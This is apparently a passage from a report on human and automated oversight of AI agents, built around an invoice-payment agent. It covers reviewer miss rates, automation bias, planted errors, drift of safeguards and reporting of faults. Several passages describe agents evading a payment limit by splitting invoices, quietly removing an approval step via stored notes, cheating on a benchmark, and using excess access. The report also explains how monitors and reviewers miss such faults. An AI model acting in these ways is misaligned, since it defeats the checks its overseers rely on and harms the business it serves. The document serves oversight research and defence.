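Experts also miss more targets when those targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment where specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers in their normal clinical work, but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. The results are worse for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They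 spotted 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The invoice agent's bad runs are below that lower threshold, at 0.05 per cent of the total.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that the rarity of targets changes how much evidence people want before they report one, but does not reliably reduce their ability to tell targets from other things. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

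A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reader scores each trace for suspiciousness, and the scores of harmless and bad traces follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the reader reports every trace that scores more than 1.02 standard deviations above the harmless average, the reader misses 7 per cent of the bad traces and wrongly reports 15 per cent of the harmless ones. If the reader becomes more reluctant to report and raises the threshold to 1.98, false reports fall to about 2 per cent but misses rise to 30 per cent, even though the reader can tell bad traces from harmless ones as well as before.

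Feedback after every image made the effect larger. It usually confirmed that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthened the habit of answering "nothing". Engineers who read traces rarely get such immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

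Reading a trace takes longer than scanning an image, and the fault may lie in the relation between two entries rather than in one object, so the game's figure of 27 per cent may not apply. If it did, the team's random reading would catch one bad run every year and a half instead of every seven months. A monitor also helps by raising the share of bad runs among the traces that people read from 0.05 per cent to about 4 per cent. Bad runs would still be rare by laboratory standards, since most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2 and 5 per cent.

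### Trusting the monitor too much

A monitor also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An engineer at the wholesaler makes an error of commission by blocking a legitimate part-payment because the monitor flagged it. Overlooking a strange payment because the monitor did not flag it is an error of omission, which is probably more dangerous because nobody reports a missing flag.

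The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra work or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An engineer who has to fill in a long form for every fault therefore has a reason to accept the agent's version. Engineers who chose to work for an AI vendor probably think well of AI, though nobody has tested whether this makes them worse reviewers.

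*Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on a system if they have to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. The wholesaler's team could therefore hide the monitor's verdict on a mix of flagged and unflagged traces until the reader has recorded a judgement. Explanations from the AI are a less dependable remedy. They reduce over-reliance when they make the output easy to verify, but can otherwise increase it.

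### Experiments with people who supervise agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an engineer's daily work. They gave 36 people each a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed visibly in another third, and had a silent defect in the rest, which passed the standard checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

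Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced where each attempt broke down:

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was specific to the task | 40 |
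| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by inspecting and editing the code. Almost everyone did some checking, but the largest share of missed defects came from people who made generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent whether its code was right. Five people had proof of a defect on their screen and misread it.

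One of the tasks closely resembles the invoice agent's work. The code had to add up a customer's approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the agent ignored the refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. Participants fixed 75 per cent of cases in this task but only 8 per cent in the hardest one, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

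Knowledge of the work helped more than familiarity with agents. The six beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the pattern holds in accounting, an experienced clerk could be a better reviewer than an engineer who knows agents well but has never closed a month's books.

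A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. The wholesaler's agent completes about 2,000 correct runs for each bad one.

Three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with twelve people, looked at how an agent presents its work. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of the affected participants noticed. In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using different summaries. They recognised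 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

Supervision can also use up attention that people need elsewhere. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that overseeing agents on websites with manipulative designs increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention.

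### Redesigning the checks

Most of these experiments asked people to find mistakes in a system that someone else had built, whereas an embedded team can also change the system. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent in real time, and often relied on spot checks or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. But they also configured agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes and revised the agents' plans before work began. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one large technology company, so other workplaces may differ.

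Suppose that four of the wholesaler's ten monthly bad runs are split payments. The monitor and its readers catch 56 per cent of them, or about two. If the team instead checked the €5,000 limit against whole invoices, and the payments carried the correct invoice number, it would catch all four every month, however tired the readers were. The total catch would rise from 5.6 to about 7.4 bad runs a month. A stricter version of this check could stop the second payment before it left the bank.

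Some evidence suggests that people can learn to choose better checks. Between the two rounds of their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but more of those checks tested the right thing, and participants understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the gain. Participants' confidence in their incorrect solutions did not fall significantly.

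Adding a new test is probably a better remedy than redesigning the display. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features of their earlier designs in one interface. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than users of the old display were. The new display still relied on the agent's own account of its work. A rule that checks the bank's records uses a source the agent did not write, so there is good reason to expect it to work better, although nobody has compared the two approaches at a customer's site.

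The reply is therefore partly right, but it applies only to faults that someone has already noticed or imagined, and the wholesaler's own IT staff could write the same rule. If an embedded team writes it, the rule will keep catching split payments after the engineers leave, but a count of the faults they personally noticed would leave those out.

### Measuring the team with planted errors

A single company can also plant known faults, as in the trial outlined earlier. The finance manager could copy twenty real traces, change one detail in each so that it shows a bad run, and slip the copies into the team's review queue. The copies must stay out of the accounting system so that no money moves and the books stay accurate. The manager keeps a sealed list of the copies and removes them from the queue afterwards.

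If the team finds 14 of the 20, its estimated sensitivity is 70 per cent, the figure assumed earlier. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. If it found 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60 to 79 per cent.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and so easier to find. Adding twenty to a month's queue of 208 flagged traces would raise the share of bad ones from about 4 to 12 per cent, and the team would probably seem better at catching errors than it normally is. Spreading the twenty over four months, at five a month, would raise the share to only about 6 per cent.

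A second reader may be a better use of the wholesaler's money than permanently planting errors to keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. If two readers each recognise 70 per cent of bad runs and their mistakes are independent, together they recognise 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. They will recognise fewer if they tend to miss the same runs.

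### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Planted errors measure how well the team catches invented faults. To estimate how many real faults remain, the wholesaler could borrow capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are marked.

Suppose that over three months the team finds 12 real faults through bank statements, complaints and its own reading, without seeing the monitor's flags. The monitor finds 20, and 8 faults are on both lists. The team has found 8 of the monitor's 20, or 40 per cent. If it finds 40 per cent of all faults, its 12 must be 40 per cent of the total, which is therefore

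12 × 20 / 8 = 30.

The team and the monitor have found 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 different faults, 4 of which only the team found. That leaves about 6 of the estimated 30 still to be found. The estimate is rough because, with such small numbers, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 24 to about 37.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same runs and period, that someone has confirmed each fault and matched the duplicates correctly, and that the two searches are independent. Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because some faults are conspicuous to everyone. Suppose that there were really 60 faults, of which 20 were conspicuous and 40 subtle:

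| Kind of fault | True number | Team finds | Monitor finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Subtle | 40 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 20 | About 8 |

The totals match those in the first example, so the formula again gives about 30, half the true number. Both searches find the same easy cases, and the resulting large overlap lowers the estimate. The formula implies that 6 faults are still unseen, when there are 36.

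OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports is an extreme case. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported, so the formula would put the number of unseen faults at zero, whether employees had reported five cases or five hundred. OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion, which would be unsafe if the monitor and the employees had both found mainly the obvious cases.

The estimate can also be too high. If the team looks only at bank statements and the monitor only at traces, they may find different kinds of fault, so the overlap will be small and the estimate inflated. If the team reads only the traces that the monitor has flagged, it can never find a fault that the monitor missed, and the comparison is useless. The team therefore has to do some searching before it sees the flags.

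The 4 faults that only the team found were counted, not estimated, so that figure requires no assumption about independence. The wholesaler would still have to ask its clerks which of those faults they had already noticed before crediting the team with all 4.

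## How workarounds become routine and what remains when the team leaves

An embedded team's rule for catching split payments works only while it stays switched on and someone deals with the payments it stops. Such rules take time every day and rarely show a benefit, so people look for ways around them. A workaround is an informal way of getting work done that bypasses a rule, safeguard or fault. As workarounds accumulate, they cause drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice away from the rules under which people judged the system safe.

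### How a bypass becomes normal

Suppose the team has set the invoice agent to hold any payment to a new bank account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. The clerk makes about thirty calls a month, at ten minutes each. One Friday a familiar supplier changes banks and nobody answers the phone, but the clerk releases the payment anyway, and the supplier gets its money. The clerk then starts skipping the call for all familiar suppliers, and later for any payment under €1,000. A new colleague learns the job by watching the clerk and never hears that the call was compulsory.

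Each step seems reasonable because the previous one did no harm, but that is weak evidence that the next is safe. If a fraudster sends false bank details about once a year, at random, the chance that a period of t years contains no attempt is e^(−t). That is 92 per cent for one month, 78 per cent for three months and 61 per cent for six. So half a year without calls will probably go well even if the calls are essential, and the clerk will save five hours every month.

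The loss of a safeguard is even harder to notice when there are others behind it. Imagine that the wholesaler has three independent checks, each of which stops 90 per cent of bad payments, and that the agent attempts ten bad payments a month:

| Checks still in use | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|
| Three | One every eight years |
| Two | One every ten months |
| One | One a month |
| None | Ten a month |

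Dropping the first check makes losses ten times as frequent, but the staff would typically go most of a year without seeing one. By then someone may have dropped the next check too.

### Three explanations of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and accidents. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and these two pressures turn the variations into a steady movement towards the accident boundary.

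Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money in their own area, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this kind of drift in a computer simulation, which shows that such pressures are enough to produce drift in principle, but not that they caused any particular accident.

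Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) uses the term "practical drift" for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." The book is about an accident in April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Under the written orders, fighters had to sweep the area before any other allied aircraft entered. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, explains that the helicopters made frequent trips to a town just inside the area and had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency, which the operation's commander understood to be a safety measure. Both adaptations made sense to the helicopter crews, but they became dangerous when fighter pilots assumed that everyone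 followed the written order.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Engineers knew about problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. They repeatedly repaired them and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

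In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which suggested the repair had worked. Unprecedented damage seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look like normal operation. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so each formal review confirmed the engineers' judgement instead of testing it.

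| Account | What changes | Why it continues | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | How close to an accident people work | Other safeguards hide the loss of one | Purchasing and finance each drop a check because they rely on the other's |
| Snook | What one group does, while the written rule stays the same | The group's own version works until another group relies on the rule | Clerks stop telephoning, but the engineers design the monitor on the assumption that they still do |
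| Vaughan | What people regard as acceptable | Past success and formal reviews confirm the judgement | The monthly report lists split payments as a known, harmless issue |

These accounts suggest different remedies. Enforcing the written rule would help with the clerks who no longer telephone, but not with the monthly report, because the people who write it are already following procedure. Rasmussen expects safety campaigns to work only as long as someone keeps them up, and people to use up any extra safety margin. He recommends showing people where the boundary is. The wholesaler could do this by displaying the number of unverified bank accounts it pays each month. That number would rise long before the first fraud.

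All three accounts start from accidents. Investigators rarely examine organisations that bend their rules for years without harm, so the accounts can explain how drift leads to disaster but can't show how often it does.

### What nurses did with barcode scanners

Hospitals provide better evidence on everyday workarounds. In many of them, nurses scan one barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, and the computer warns them if the two don't match the prescription. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied these systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail. They examined a month of logs from four hospitals, covering about 308,000 administrations of medicine.

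They identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff omitted a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, staff recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorised steps. For example, staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes and supply rooms, or wore them on their sleeves, so they could scan a copy instead of the wristband.

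Nurses overrode the system, recording a dose without a confirming scan, for 10.3 per cent of medicines and 4.2 per cent of patients. These rates don't measure how common workarounds were, because a nurse who scans a copied barcode from a doorframe leaves the same record as one who scans the wristband. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 administrations, based on disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The two studies counted different things in different places, but the gap between their figures is a good reason not to rely on logs alone. Similarly, a record of the clerk's approvals at the wholesaler shows who clicked, but not whether they read the invoice.

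Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, including 12 organisational and 11 technological ones. Batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some barcodes and made them unreadable. The pharmacy might send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet.

Most workarounds also had several causes. The researchers linked 19 of the 31 causes to giving a medicine without scanning it, so replacing every battery would still have left 18. A 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists inflexible design and inadequate maintenance among the obstacles.

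A workaround is therefore also evidence about the tool. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds and many that responded to design faults. They doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help, and argue that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. The scanners were still worth having, since alerts apparently led nurses at the four hospitals to change what they were about to do 23,828 times in one year.

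The study did not measure harm to patients. It may also have missed the oldest workarounds, because hospitals could already have adopted some of them as "best practices". *Why digital health fails silently* (2026) similarly argues that incident reports often record a workaround only when it stops working. Until then, the workaround can hide the fault from both the hospital and the vendor.

### How an agent's safeguards wear away

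Agents give people similar reasons to bypass safeguards. No known study has followed one company's configuration over several years, so the following account combines scattered evidence with inference.

Permissions tend to widen because people notice missing access much sooner than excess access. If the invoice agent can't open a folder, it stops and someone complains. An administrator in a hurry may then give it the whole drive. The agent works again, and nothing prompts anyone to withdraw the extra access until the agent misuses it. The token used in the PocketOS deletion granted excess access of this kind.

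Approving requests can become a habit. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. This is stronger evidence than the 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, since a careful reader would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. People who approve requests without reading them also have less reason to complain that there are too many, so the team may never learn that its approval points have stopped working.

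Instructions pile up as well. Someone adds a sentence to the agent's instructions after a complaint about a credit note, then another when the agent misreads a date. A year later there are forty such patches, and nobody remembers what most of them were for. Adding another is much easier than finding out which ones matter. To do that, the wholesaler could remove each patch in turn and rerun its tests, but with 500 test invoices this would take 20,000 runs, as many as the agent performs in a month. It would also miss patches that matter only in combination, and forty patches form 780 pairs.

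A model update can then change what the patches do. In peralice's small experiment, the line that labelled a task as part of a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but hardly affected Fable 5.1. The result suggests that the same words can affect successive models very differently, although the line wasn't a safety instruction. A patch that made an overconfident model ask the clerk more often might make its successor ask about every invoice, and the clerk might respond by approving them all.

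Agents can also contribute to drift. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) argues that people can lose control of agents gradually, through a series of actions that are each reasonable. If the invoice agent keeps notes between runs, it might record that the clerk always approves a certain supplier and stop asking for approval, which would remove the safeguard without anyone having decided to remove it.

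### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with around 9 per cent for more experienced users.

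Drift, in which people check less as they grow used to the agent, may explain only part of the rise in automatic approval. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have wanted more automation from the start and changed the setting later. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting than other users to begin with.

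Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic suggests asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

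The argument against having people approve every action is convincing, given how poorly they read prompts. The interruption rate is weaker evidence that they are watching for misbehaviour. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent came when Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Some of these interruptions may have stopped an agent overstepping its limits, but many were attempts to get the work done.

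The interruption rate also depends on how many actions the agent takes per turn. If automatic approval doubles that number, interrupting 9 per cent of turns means fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5 per cent did before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

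Figures from Anthropic's own staff are just as hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, because they were watching it less closely, or both.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but they are less useful against an agent that splits a payment to avoid asking.

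Anthropic points out that most of these data come from programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. Supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The clerk can't stop a payment by interrupting the invoice agent after the money has left the bank. The wholesaler could let the agent read and match invoices without approval, have the clerk focus on reviewing payments, and plant errors to test whether the clerk catches them.

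### Workarounds that the team creates

An embedded team is well placed to find workarounds in its first weeks because the clerks' habits are still unfamiliar. Vaughan notes that flying with known damage seemed normal inside NASA and seemed deviant only to outsiders, after the accidents. The team's engineers also become insiders as they stay longer.

Deployment teams also have deadlines. Suppose that on day 40 of a 45-day engagement, the invoice agent still can't write to the ledger because the finance department hasn't approved its account. An engineer connects it through an administrator's account, planning to change this after the launch, but moves on to another problem once the demonstration goes well. If the wholesaler closes that account when the team leaves, the agent stops working; otherwise, the agent keeps administrator powers that nobody meant it to have.

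An engineer's shortcut can do more damage than a clerk's or a nurse's. A nurse who skips a scan puts one patient at risk, but an engineer who switches off a check removes it from all 20,000 of the month's invoices and can also delete the test that would have revealed the change.

It is not known how often embedded engineers use such workarounds. They have a motive to, because vendors promise customers business results. Vaughan found that NASA's launch schedule left no time to thoroughly analyze problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A team that has promised a launch date may likewise put off fixing any fault that doesn't stop the agent.

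One precaution is to give every exception an end date. The agent's use of the administrator's account could lapse after 14 days unless the finance manager renews it in writing. If everyone forgot about it, the agent would lose access. The team could add the end date to its FRAME-style record of each change. The record should also name everyone who relies on the original rule. Such a list might have warned the fighter pilots in Iraq.

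### Gartner's forecast of abandoned agents

The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2028, 70 per cent of enterprises will abandon agents built by vendors' forward deployed engineers, because costs have soared and the enterprises can't develop the agents on their own (reported in Gibson, 2026, *Three-phase solution to avoid agentic AI FDE catastrophe*). Gartner also predicts that through 2028, fewer than 20 per cent of engagements will turn a shared customer need into a feature of the vendor's core product.

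These are forecasts, and their basis is not public. Mizan (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineering handover*, found no coverage that explained how Gartner arrived at the 70 per cent. Mizan, who runs a firm that supplies such engineers, has an interest in the subject. It is also unclear whether the 70 per cent refers to all enterprises or only to those that buy such agents, and whether "abandon" includes replacing a custom agent with the vendor's standard product. Quoting the figure as a failure rate would therefore be misleading.

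Even if Gartner's numbers are right, a greater danger for oversight than abandonment is that the wholesaler ends an expensive contract but keeps the agent running, with nobody on its staff who can safely change it. Abandonment is safer because an agent that has been switched off cannot misbehave.

Gartner's advice partly addresses this danger. Gartner recommends that customers settle knowledge transfer, intellectual property and exit terms before signing, have their own experts work alongside the engineers, and end the engagement on schedule even if internal teams aren't ready. A timely exit keeps the customer from paying fees indefinitely, but it would leave unready staff in charge of an agent they can't control. The wholesaler could keep to the exit date and restrict the agent until its staff catch up, for example by letting it prepare payments but not send them.

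### How long safeguards last without outside support

No known study has followed an agent's safeguards after an embedded team has left. NASA's record between its two shuttle accidents offers a comparison, although a space agency is very different from a wholesaler. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended reforms, and NASA carried out many of them. It tracked anomalies over time, let engineers take part in every level of prelaunch review, and brought astronauts into management. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up because of another problem that NASA had long known about and accepted.

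Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, reports that some of the reforms were never fully carried out. The commission wanted an independent safety office with authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Other reforms took effect, but NASA undid them over time, partly because of decisions by the White House and Congress. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of the reversal was due to ordinary forgetting.

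Vaughan also describes how NASA, before Challenger, saved money by relying more on contractors for safety, and how many of its own experts ended up at desks supervising them. This made NASA more dependent on the contractors and weakened its own expertise. If the wholesaler's clerks leave all the checking to the embedded team, they may likewise be worse at it by the time the team leaves.

Occasional visits probably won't make up for this. NASA's outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and safety staff learned of a problem only if the engineers had already classed it as serious. An engineer who returns to the wholesaler once a quarter and reads a summary written by the people who run the agent would have much the same difficulty.

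### What a handover has to include

For oversight to continue, the team needs to leave behind tests, monitors, a log of adaptations and a named owner. The wholesaler can check each of them while the engineers are still there:

| What the team leaves | What it should contain | How to check it before the team goes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Real invoices with known results, including every fault found so far | The wholesaler's own staff test a new version of the model without help |
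| Monitors | Alerts, and a person with time to read them | The finance manager plants errors and counts how many the staff catch |
| Log of adaptations | Each change, its reason, its end date and who relies on the old rule | Staff pick five instructions and explain why each exists |
| Named owner | One person with the authority to stop the agent and money for its upkeep | The owner stops the agent and the clerks process a day's invoices by hand |

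The monitor is the easiest of these to hand over in name only. It raises roughly 208 flags a month, which take about 35 hours to read at ten minutes each. If the engineers leave and nobody takes over reading them, nobody will act on the flags, but the dashboard will still show a working monitor. The wholesaler would then have to hire someone or restrict the agent.

The owner should not be a manager whose main target is the number of invoices processed, because safety and speed would then compete for the same person's attention and budget, as they did at NASA. The owner also has to close the engineers' accounts, and should first check that the agent doesn't depend on any of them.

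Mizan proposes a test of ownership with twelve yes-or-no questions about code, tests, operations, knowledge and exit. He adds one measure, the "time to first unaided change", which is the number of days from the handover until the client's own engineer changes the live system without contacting the vendor. The measure is untested, but it's simple and hard to satisfy with paperwork. Its serious weakness is that a clerk who switched off an annoying approval on the first day would produce an excellent score, so the wholesaler should count only changes that pass the tests and appear in the log.

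These checks describe the agent only as of the day the team leaves. Koppel and colleagues expect new workarounds whenever the technology or the work changes, and recommend that hospitals keep examining how staff use the scanners. The wholesaler could repeat the planted-error test every six months and after each model update. If the staff found 14 of 20 errors at the handover and 12 six months later, the difference could easily be chance. A drop to 7 would be a good reason to watch how the clerks work.

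## Whether faults found on site get reported

When an embedded team fixes a fault in the wholesaler's agent, other companies that use the same agent benefit only if someone tells the people who can fix the product or warn its users. Research in hospitals suggests that skilled staff seldom report such faults, and an experiment in India suggests that honest reporting depends partly on who pays.

### From one engineer to everyone else

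| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to the vendor's product team | Someone writes up the fault and attaches the trace | The local fix already works, and the next task is waiting |
| Vendor to model maker | Someone shows that the model contributed to the fault | Nobody kept the trace, or the contract forbids sharing it |
| Vendor to other customers | The vendor sends a warning or a fix | A warning could cost sales |
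| Vendor or customer to a public authority | The fault meets the legal definition of an incident | Most faults fall far short of it |

The vendor's developers can do little with a report that the agent sometimes splits invoices. They need the trace to rerun the case and see whether the model, the instructions or the payment tool was at fault. If the wholesaler deletes traces after 30 days and someone only notices the splitting in a quarterly review, the evidence is gone. The model maker may not have a copy either, because some business customers arrange for it to keep none of their data.

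A trace that survives will contain suppliers' names, prices and bank details. The wholesaler's contract may forbid the team to share these with outsiders, which would include both the vendor and the model maker if an integrator employs the engineers. An engineer could try to reproduce the fault with invented invoices, but that takes time and the fault may not recur. These contracts are rarely public, so it is unclear how often they block a report.

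The engineer's employer also has a commercial reason not to report faults. A written report that the agent evaded a payment limit could delay the contract's renewal. An engineer who is worried about the renewal can describe the repair as an improvement. The vendor then receives a suggestion about how payment limits should work, without learning that its agent evaded one. The suggestion may not change the product either, if Gartner is right that few engagements will turn a shared customer need into a product feature.

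### What nurses did after fixing a problem

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied what front-line staff do after working around an obstacle. In 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, they saw 194 failures. They had chosen eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. Of the failures, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicines for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that interrupted the work, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information.

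For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to carry on caring for the patient, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. Only 7 per cent of their responses did anything about the cause, even counting any attempt to draw attention to it. In a related study, according to PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, staff changed the system to prevent a recurrence in only one instance.

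One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. The patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now short, and whoever supplied the linen never learned that the nurse's unit had received too little. In a rare case where a nurse did report a fault, a child had arrived on a specialised intensive-care bed that should have stayed behind. The nurse returned the bed and telephoned the manager of the intensive-care unit so that the colleague who had made the mistake would not repeat it.

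The nurses worked hard, and nine of the ten whom the researchers watched for an entire shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. But they had little spare time, and 70 per cent of those interviewed believed that their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Most also found it satisfying to solve a problem themselves. When they needed help, they often asked someone they were close to rather than the person best placed to correct the cause.

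Skill can make this worse. Tucker found that the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around problems and rarely dealt with the root cause (Harvard Gazette, 2002). A good workaround left no sign of the problem because it avoided the delay that might have alerted a manager.

An embedded engineer has more time and authority to change a system than a nurse does, so the figure of 93 per cent may be too pessimistic for engineers. Most of the nurses' problems were also minor, and people may be more willing to report an agent that evades a payment limit than a shortage of linen. But an engineer who removes the cause of a fault at the wholesaler has fixed it for only one customer and left the vendor's product unchanged.

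The vendor doesn't need a report from every site. Suppose ten companies use the same agent and each company's team finds and repairs the split payments. The vendor dismisses a single report as a local oddity but investigates if it receives two or more. If each team reports with probability q, the chance of at least two reports is 1 − (1 − q)^10 − 10q(1 − q)^9.

| Chance that each team reports | At least one report | At least two reports |
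|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | 15% |
| 20% | 89% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

If ten teams found the fault, the vendor would probably never investigate at the nurses' reporting rate, but almost certainly would at 50 per cent. The formula assumes that the teams decide independently. If they all work under the same contract terms, or for a manager who dislikes bad news, all ten may fail to report it.

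Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend time where the work happens, make it safe to admit mistakes, and act on what they hear. Their ideal employee is a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the department responsible. A vendor could require such reports by keeping each repair open until the engineer has added the fault to a list that covers all customers.

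### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Engineers may also have reasons to report less than they know. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

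A control group of plants kept the old system. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated a random selection of these auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. This fall is modest, but it means that more honest reports changed what the plants did.

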